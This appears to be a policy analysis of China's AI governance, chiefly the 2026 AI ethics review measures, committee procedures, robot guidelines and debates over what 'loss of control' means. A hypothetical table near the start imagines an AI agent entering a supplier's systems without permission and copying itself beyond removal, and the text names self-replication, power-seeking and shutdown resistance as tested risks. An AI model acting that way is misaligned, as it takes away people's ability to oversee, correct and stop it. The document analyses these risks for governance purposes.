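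Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University fears that competition between countries will weaken AI safety. She told CCTV News (央视新闻) that if every country believes it has to win, safety might receive less than a tenth of total investment, and safeguards will fall behind as models grow stronger.

### Do officials mean what safety researchers mean?

In ordinary Chinese, 失控 (loss of control) can mean either that a thing no longer works according to rules or people's wishes, or that people can no longer operate and manage it. A lift that stops between floors is out of control in the first sense but not the second, because a technician can still switch it off. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing, although CCID offered one that year.

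Safety researchers do not agree on a definition either. Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI for deception, reviewed their definitions and found that some require only a loss of reliable direction or oversight, while others require that people have no clear way to regain control. It proposes distinguishing deviation from "bounded" and "strict" loss of control.

To compare these meanings, suppose a water company uses an AI agent to run its pumps.

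| What happens | Who would include it |
|---|---|
| An attack from outside makes the agent run the pumps wrongly | TC260, in a 2024 passage on risks to the economy and society |
| Staff rely on the agent for so long that they forget how to run the pumps | CCID |
| The agent enters a supplier's computers without permission, and engineers stop it the next day | TC260 in 2026, and researchers with a broad definition |
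| The agent copies itself elsewhere and nobody can remove it | TC260 in 2024 and 2025, and researchers with a strict definition |

The last two rows are good evidence that China's technical officials and safety researchers often mean the same thing by loss of control. Self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to shutdown are standard topics in AI safety research. TC260 now describes several of them in much the same terms, and CAICT tests for them. Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology, who wrote an official commentary on version 2.0, also understood the new principle as a defence against risks to human survival.

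The first two rows are counterevidence, since neither involves an AI that resists anyone. Practice has also lagged. Concordia AI noted that a standards body only briefly mentioned the risks of the most advanced AI in its 2025 guidelines on AI emergencies.

Slogans are less reliable evidence than either. In a text on national security, "controllable" may refer only to independence from foreign suppliers. Yet in *AI Safety in China #20*, Concordia AI took a 2025 essay on national security as a sign of concern about loss of control, partly because the essay repeated the phrase "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable". A text is better evidence of that concern if it describes AI acting against its users' wishes and proposes a response. Version 3.0 meets this standard, but Chen Yixin's article, as reported, does not.

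A deeper difference is over whose control matters. Sheehan and Singer describe one of the Party's fears as AI escaping "human—and therefore the party's—control". For most purposes, human control and Party control are the same, because an agent that nobody can stop would be as much of a problem for the Party as for anyone else. But a chatbot that obeys its user and discusses banned political subjects would be a failure of control only for the Party, the kind of failure for which China has the most binding rules.

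## Ethics review: how the principles became a procedure

Most Chinese documents that call for controllable AI leave developers to decide what to do about it. The March 2026 trial measures on AI ethics review instead give an ethics committee the job of examining AI projects before they start and while they are running. The committee can refuse to approve a project or order it to stop.

### From general principles to an AI checklist

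The procedure began with two documents about science in general. In March 2022 the Party and State Council offices issued the *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics*, which set five principles for all research: promote human well-being, respect the right to life, be fair, control risks reasonably, and be open. None of them requires that people be able to control a technology once it exists.

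The trial measures of 2023 turned the opinions into a procedure. *Trial guidelines unveiled to tighten management of sci-tech ethics review* (Jiang, 2023) reports that the ministries wanted to fix unclear responsibilities and irregular procedures in existing reviews. According to Mondaq (2023), a committee needs at least seven members, at least five must attend a meeting, and a decision needs the support of two thirds of those present. Some riskier projects also need an expert re-review (专家复核), in which the authorities convene experts to check the committee's work.

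The 2023 measures covered AI alongside medicine and the life sciences. Committees had to check that algorithms followed several principles, including controllability, but the measures did not explain how to tell whether an algorithm was controllable.

The industry ministry and nine other departments issued the AI measures on 20 March 2026 and announced them on 3 April (Xinhua, *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance*, 2026). Article 3 keeps the five principles of 2022 and adds two more, protecting privacy and ensuring that AI is controllable and trustworthy (确保可控可信). The Ethical Norms of 2021 use the same Chinese phrase in a heading, but they are only guidance. The 2026 measures make this principle part of what a committee must examine.

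### Who applies and who decides

The measures cover AI research and development in China that may create ethical risks for human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. The project leader applies to the ethics committee of their own university, institute, hospital or company. If the institution has no committee, or its committee cannot do the review, the project leader applies to a service centre, which local or national authorities may set up to review projects for other institutions.

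The duty to have an ethics committee rests on an article of the 2023 measures about research in ethically sensitive fields. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), a translation with commentary, describes the duty slightly too broadly when it states that every institution developing AI must have a committee. A factory that trains a program to count parts, for example, probably does not need one.

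Applicants describe the algorithm, the data, the tests and the people who will use the product. They also submit an assessment of the risks, plans for monitoring and emergencies, and a signed promise to follow the rules. The committee then chooses one of three procedures:

- **General:** at least five members meet, including experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. Outside advisers may attend but not vote.
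- **Simplified:** two or more members review a project whose risks are no greater than those of daily life, a small change to an approved plan, or a project that has not changed much since its last review. If they disagree, have doubts or want to refuse, the project goes to the general procedure.
- **Emergency:** the committee normally finishes within 72 hours, for example during an epidemic. If the project also needs an expert re-review, the committee's part should normally take no more than 36 hours.

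Under the general procedure, the committee has 30 days, which it may extend in complicated cases, to approve the project, reject it, or send it back for revision and another review. Geopolitechs translates the last option as "approval after modification", which suggests that approval is certain. The Chinese, 修改后再审, means only that the committee will review the revised plan.

An applicant who disagrees with a decision has three working days to appeal to the committee that made it, and if the grounds are good, the committee makes a new decision within seven. The measures give no right of appeal to patients, workers or others whom an approved project might harm, though authorities and institutions must provide a way to report violations.

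After approving the project, the committee normally reviews it at least once a year. Between reviews, the person in charge must report any change in the risks. If necessary, the committee can suspend or end the project.

### What a committee checks under "controllable"

Article 15 has six headings: human well-being, fairness, controllability and trustworthiness, transparency, traceable responsibility, and privacy. Under controllability and trustworthiness, the committee examines:

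- whether the system is robust enough to cope with open environments, extreme situations and interference
- whether users (使用者) can control, guide and intervene in its basic operation
- whether the developers have a plan for continuous monitoring and another for emergencies

This combines the two earlier meanings of "controllable", as a quality of the system and as a power that people hold. The measures also specify that users should have control, whereas the 2021 Norms referred only to "human beings".

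But the power is narrower, because the measures omit the 2021 rights to refuse an AI service and to leave it. They also omit an explicit right to halt the system, although a committee could reasonably treat stopping as a form of intervention. The measures do not define "user" either. When a bank's program decides who gets a loan, the user is presumably the bank employee, so the customer has no control under this heading.

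The wording about "basic operation" is also ambiguous. CSET and Geopolitechs both take it to mean that users can intervene in the system's basic operations, but the Chinese text could also mean that users have basic controls for intervening in the system. A few buttons might satisfy the second reading, whereas the first would require a developer to let people intervene in how the system works.

The measures require committees to check for safeguards against "algorithmic exploitation" (算法压榨) as part of reviewing fairness, but they do not require that a delivery rider or dispatcher be able to override a route. Geopolitechs goes further than the measures when it reports that ride-hailing and food delivery systems must now let people override the algorithm to protect workers from exploitation.

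### Projects that need a second review

An annex lists three kinds of project that need expert re-review:

1. human-machine systems (人机融合系统) that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions, or life and health
2. models, applications and systems able to mobilise public opinion or steer social consciousness
3. highly autonomous decision systems for settings where there are risks to safety or health

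All three were already on the 2023 list. The industry and science ministries can change the list as needed.

The institution's own committee reviews the project first. If it approves, the institution applies for re-review, usually to the provincial authorities. Large companies owned by the central government, and universities, institutes and hospitals directly under central bodies, apply to the relevant national department instead. A panel of experts then has 30 days to check whether the committee's opinion follows the rules and is reasonable. The committee makes its final decision based on the panel's opinion, and normally reviews the project at least every six months afterwards. If the risks change greatly, the project goes through both reviews again.

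Under Article 26, systems that recommend content, generate it or imitate faces and voices may skip the re-review if they already go through registration, filing or approval and that process covers ethics. In its explanation of the measures, the industry ministry says this makes compliance easier for companies. The exception will probably apply most often to models that can steer public opinion, because many of them already have to file with the internet regulator. Highly autonomous systems in hospitals or factories are less likely to qualify.

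The list's scope is vague. "Human-machine system" could cover only devices joined to the body, such as brain implants, or also include chatbots that people confide in. The measures also do not define "highly autonomous". Since the institution applies for the re-review, it has some room to describe its system as less autonomous than it is.

### What changed after the draft

The ministries published a draft for comment in August 2025, and CSET has translated it. The annex is essentially the same in both versions, but several changes elsewhere in the text affect human control.

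| | Draft, August 2025 | Final text, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have a committee | Institutions with the necessary conditions | Institutions covered by the 2023 measures |
| Risks that applicants assess | Intended use, misuse and abuse | Expected use |
| Emergencies | Developers can act in time | Developers have a plan |
| Records | Must make it possible to find the person responsible | Must make each stage traceable |
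| Human well-being and privacy | No separate headings | A heading for each |
| Service centres | No rule against doing both reviews of one project | May not do both |
| Laws named for penalties | Science and Technology Progress Law | Also the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information |

The final version is stricter about institutions. A company can no longer avoid having a committee by claiming that it lacks the right conditions. The rule that service centres can't check their own work is also an improvement, because they would have little reason to find mistakes in it.

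The changes for developers are less encouraging. Applicants no longer have to cover misuse in the risk assessment, although attackers and careless users can make a well-designed system do harm. A committee can still raise misuse when it considers interference. The test is also easier to pass because it now requires a written plan instead of the ability to act in time, and a team could have an excellent plan but nobody on duty to carry it out.

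### A triage system goes through review

Suppose Dr Meng's team at a city hospital is developing software for the emergency department. The software uses each patient's pulse, temperature and answers to a few questions to decide who sees a doctor at once and who waits. No nurse approves these decisions. The team wants to test the software on real patients.

Dr Meng applies to the hospital's committee, and five members attend the meeting. Approval requires two thirds of them, so at least four must agree. They begin with robustness and ask what happens if a thermometer breaks, or if a coach crash brings in 40 people at once. Dr Meng has tested only the first case.

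The committee next asks who can intervene. The nurses can see the queue but cannot change it, so the system fails this part of the test if the nurses are its users. A patient whose chest pain gets worse in the waiting room also needs some way to reach a person. It is unclear whether the patient counts as a user, but a careful committee would want this anyway.

The committee sends the plan back. Dr Meng's team lets nurses move any patient up the queue, adds a call button, and hands the whole queue to the nurses if a sensor fails or too many patients arrive. The committee then gives its preliminary approval.

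Because the system makes decisions by itself and a mistake could kill someone, the hospital also applies to the province for expert re-review. If each body takes the full 30 days, the two reviews take 60 days, plus time to revise the plan. The panel might notice that nobody has decided how many nurses must be on duty to take over the queue. The checklist doesn't mention staffing, but an emergency plan without enough staff would be hard to call reasonable.

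After approval, the monitoring plan matters more than the next formal review. Suppose the software assesses 300 patients a day and classifies 240 of them as safe to wait. If one in 200 of those 240 is seriously ill, it makes an average of 1.2 dangerous mistakes a day, or about 216 in six months. A committee that relied on the six-month review would find out far too late. The team should have a nurse check a sample of waiting patients every day, and the trial should be suspended automatically if mistakes reach a set limit.

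The measures do not set such a limit or explain how accurate a system must be. Guidelines on AI medical imaging research, which the national ethics committee's medical subcommittee published in August 2026, are a little more specific. According to *Science and Technology Daily*, under the guidelines an algorithm's sensitivity and specificity should meet suitable standards, and researchers should repeat their tests with different equipment, hospitals and groups of patients. Dr Meng's committee could use these criteria, but it would still have to set the required values.

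If the team later extends the software to young children, the risks change greatly and both reviews start again. But if another hospital buys the finished product, it may not need a new ethics review, even if it has half as many nurses, because the measures mainly cover research and development. The managers who decide whether anyone has time to use the controls might therefore not have to face a committee, although the people who designed them would have.

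### The pilot programme and the action plan

In May 2026 the industry ministry announced a trial run in provinces that already have national pilot zones for AI. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) gives algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence as examples of the risks behind it. The programme ran from 1 June to 30 November. SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* (2026) describes the main tasks:

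- Each province nominated one or two cities, which were to set up ethics committees and service centres.
- Provincial authorities had to carry out at least three expert re-reviews.
- The programme as a whole was to produce more than five standards and a database of risk cases.
- The ministry checked progress every month, and cities had to submit a report at the end.

The standards and the database may be the most useful results. A committee that has never seen a triage system could look up in the database what went wrong with earlier ones. Three re-reviews are enough to test the forms and deadlines, but too few to show whether different panels would reach the same decision about similar projects.

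Regions that do well receive publicity, favourable policies and funding. This should encourage them to take part seriously, but it may also discourage them from reporting what their committees missed.

China released an international action plan on AI ethics governance at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July. Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) places the plan within the framework of the United Nations' Pact for the Future and Global Digital Compact. The plan calls on countries to manage ethics throughout an AI system's life, sort risks by type and level, and clarify who in the supply chain is responsible for what. The industry ministry will promote the plan with international organisations and wants to cooperate with developing countries in particular.

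Much of this resembles China's domestic approach, but the plan lets each country act according to its own conditions. Xinhua's summary mentions neither ethics committees nor human control. The plan may encourage other countries to review AI projects, but it doesn't require them to let a committee stop one.

### The robot guidelines of November 2026

The *Guidelines on the Ethics of Intelligent Robot Research and Development* (智能机器人研发伦理指引) describe human control in more detail than the review measures do. One of their five principles includes both "human oversight" (人类监督) and "safe and controllable". According to Xinhua's report, robots must always remain under effective human supervision and authorisation, and people must be able to stop them. People should have final control over a robot's decisions and actions, and be able to pause, adjust or terminate it when necessary.

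Gong Ke, who sits on the subcommittee that wrote the guidelines, told *Science and Technology Daily* that robots need special attention because their mistakes may be irreversible physical acts, whereas people can sometimes undo a program's mistake. Li Tao added that human safety comes first if it conflicts with efficiency.

The guidelines also include a way of switching control from the robot to a person. This improves on a simple right to stop the robot, because stopping a care robot at once while it is lifting an old man out of bed could leave him hanging in the air. A nurse needs to be able to take over and lower him.

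Robots that keep learning after they leave the laboratory are subject to stricter requirements. Developers should monitor how learning affects supervision, and keep the robot's behaviour within what people can supervise and correct. They should also specify what the robot may decide alone and the points at which a person must confirm a decision (人工确认节点). The care robot might fetch a blanket by itself but wait for a nurse's confirmation before lifting anyone. A major update, new function, increase in autonomy or change of setting calls for a new risk assessment and, if necessary, a new ethics review.

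For companion robots, control includes being able to end the relationship. Developers should assess whether users will find it hard to stop using the robot, and should give them a way to do so. They must not design the robot to increase users' attachment to it or the time they spend with it. Robots must also identify themselves as robots, since people cannot decide how to deal with a machine if they think it is a person.

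The guidelines are for reference, as *People's Daily* notes, so a company does not break the law merely by leaving out a confirmation point. They could still matter in a compulsory review, because a committee examining the care robot has to decide whether users can intervene, and the guidelines describe in detail what intervention should look like. If the robot is highly autonomous, the expert panel can use them too.

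### How far does this bind anyone?

In 2021, MERICS found a large gap between China's AI principles and what companies and officials did. Other countries had a similar gap, but MERICS thought China's was especially wide because the Communist Party relies on AI to govern and puts political security above individual rights. Many companies were reluctant to adopt safeguards that required time and money. The state was also a major customer, and companies that published ethical pledges sold facial recognition and tools for analysing ethnic minorities to the security services.

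The 2026 measures address part of this criticism, since a company in a sensitive field now needs a committee as well as a list of principles. They do much less to address cases where the state is the customer. If a company develops a surveillance system for the police, the police are the users, and the more firmly they control it, the better it meets the principle of controllability. Objections would have to be based on fairness or privacy, and another part of the government would run any expert re-review. CSET describes the draft's purpose as protecting both human lives and the "Communist Party-led social order", so a panel is unlikely to treat state control as a danger.

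Independence is a problem for ordinary commercial projects too. Committee members may work for the institution whose project they are reviewing, and rejecting a profitable product could harm their careers. The 2023 measures require some members to come from outside the institution, and the 2026 measures require institutions to give committees staff and money and to protect their independence. These rules help, but the institution still chooses the members, and only projects on the list get a second opinion from outside.

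In October 2025, an article in the *Xinmin Evening News*, a Shanghai newspaper, defended the draft for building ethics into both the organisation and the technology. A committee that guides, trains and supervises researchers can influence a project from data collection until the system is in use. This is a good argument for keeping review close to the work. Outsiders who saw only the finished triage system might have approved or rejected it, but would have found it harder to get the nurses' controls redesigned.

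Geopolitechs emphasises the services that come with the rules. Small companies can hire a centre for ethics review instead of assembling their own experts. However, centres may compete for customers by being lenient. Authorities must supervise them, but the measures do not specify how.

Committees also vary in expertise. Liu Junrong told *China Science Daily* that a committee without a relevant expert should at least bring in an independent adviser. Weak committees are a bigger problem when institutions working together accept each other's reviews, because one committee's mistake can then affect every partner. Liu supports mutual recognition because it saves time, but warns that it does not mean having no review.

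Even good experts need standards to judge against. At the first annual meeting of the national science ethics society in November 2026, Jiang Xiaojuan of the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences said that science ethics has consensus but lacks action. According to *Science and Technology Daily*, she thinks ethical principles are hard to apply because they have no concrete standards. The 2022 opinions had called for this society, but founding it took more than four years, which supports her complaint about action. Xinhua reports that the society will help write norms and standards.

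The penalties are hard to predict. The measures set no fines themselves but refer to other laws. The personal information law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of a year's turnover, but only for mishandling personal data. If Dr Meng's hospital removed the nurses' override after approval and nobody misused any data, it is unclear which penalty would apply. If the committee found out, it could stop the project, which may be a more serious threat to a research team than a fine.

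Regulators have some means of checking, because institutions must register their committees and listed projects on a national platform and submit annual reports. Wei Yiming, an expert quoted in *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026), calls the measures an important extension and refinement of China's ethics system. That is a fair description of the rules, but it leaves open whether committees change what developers build.

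Most of the evidence so far shows what companies and government bodies have done, rather than what effect it has had. In June 2026 the social networking company Soul set up an AI ethics committee, according to 澎湃新闻's *AI生态公司Soul App成立人工智能伦理与治理委员会，推动负责任的创新* (2026). In August the industry ministry said that several cities were carrying out reviews and that China had developed nearly 200 key AI standards, according to the *Beijing News*. Megvii already had a committee in 2021, but MERICS could not tell whether it had changed anything.

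The pilot cities' final reports could provide better evidence if they include how many projects committees rejected, sent back or stopped, and why. A very low number would be hard to interpret, because developers might have improved their plans before applying. Examples of changes, such as a control that a committee made a company add, would help more. Asking doctors again whether their hospital has a review procedure for AI would also be useful, since only about one in six said it did in 2024.
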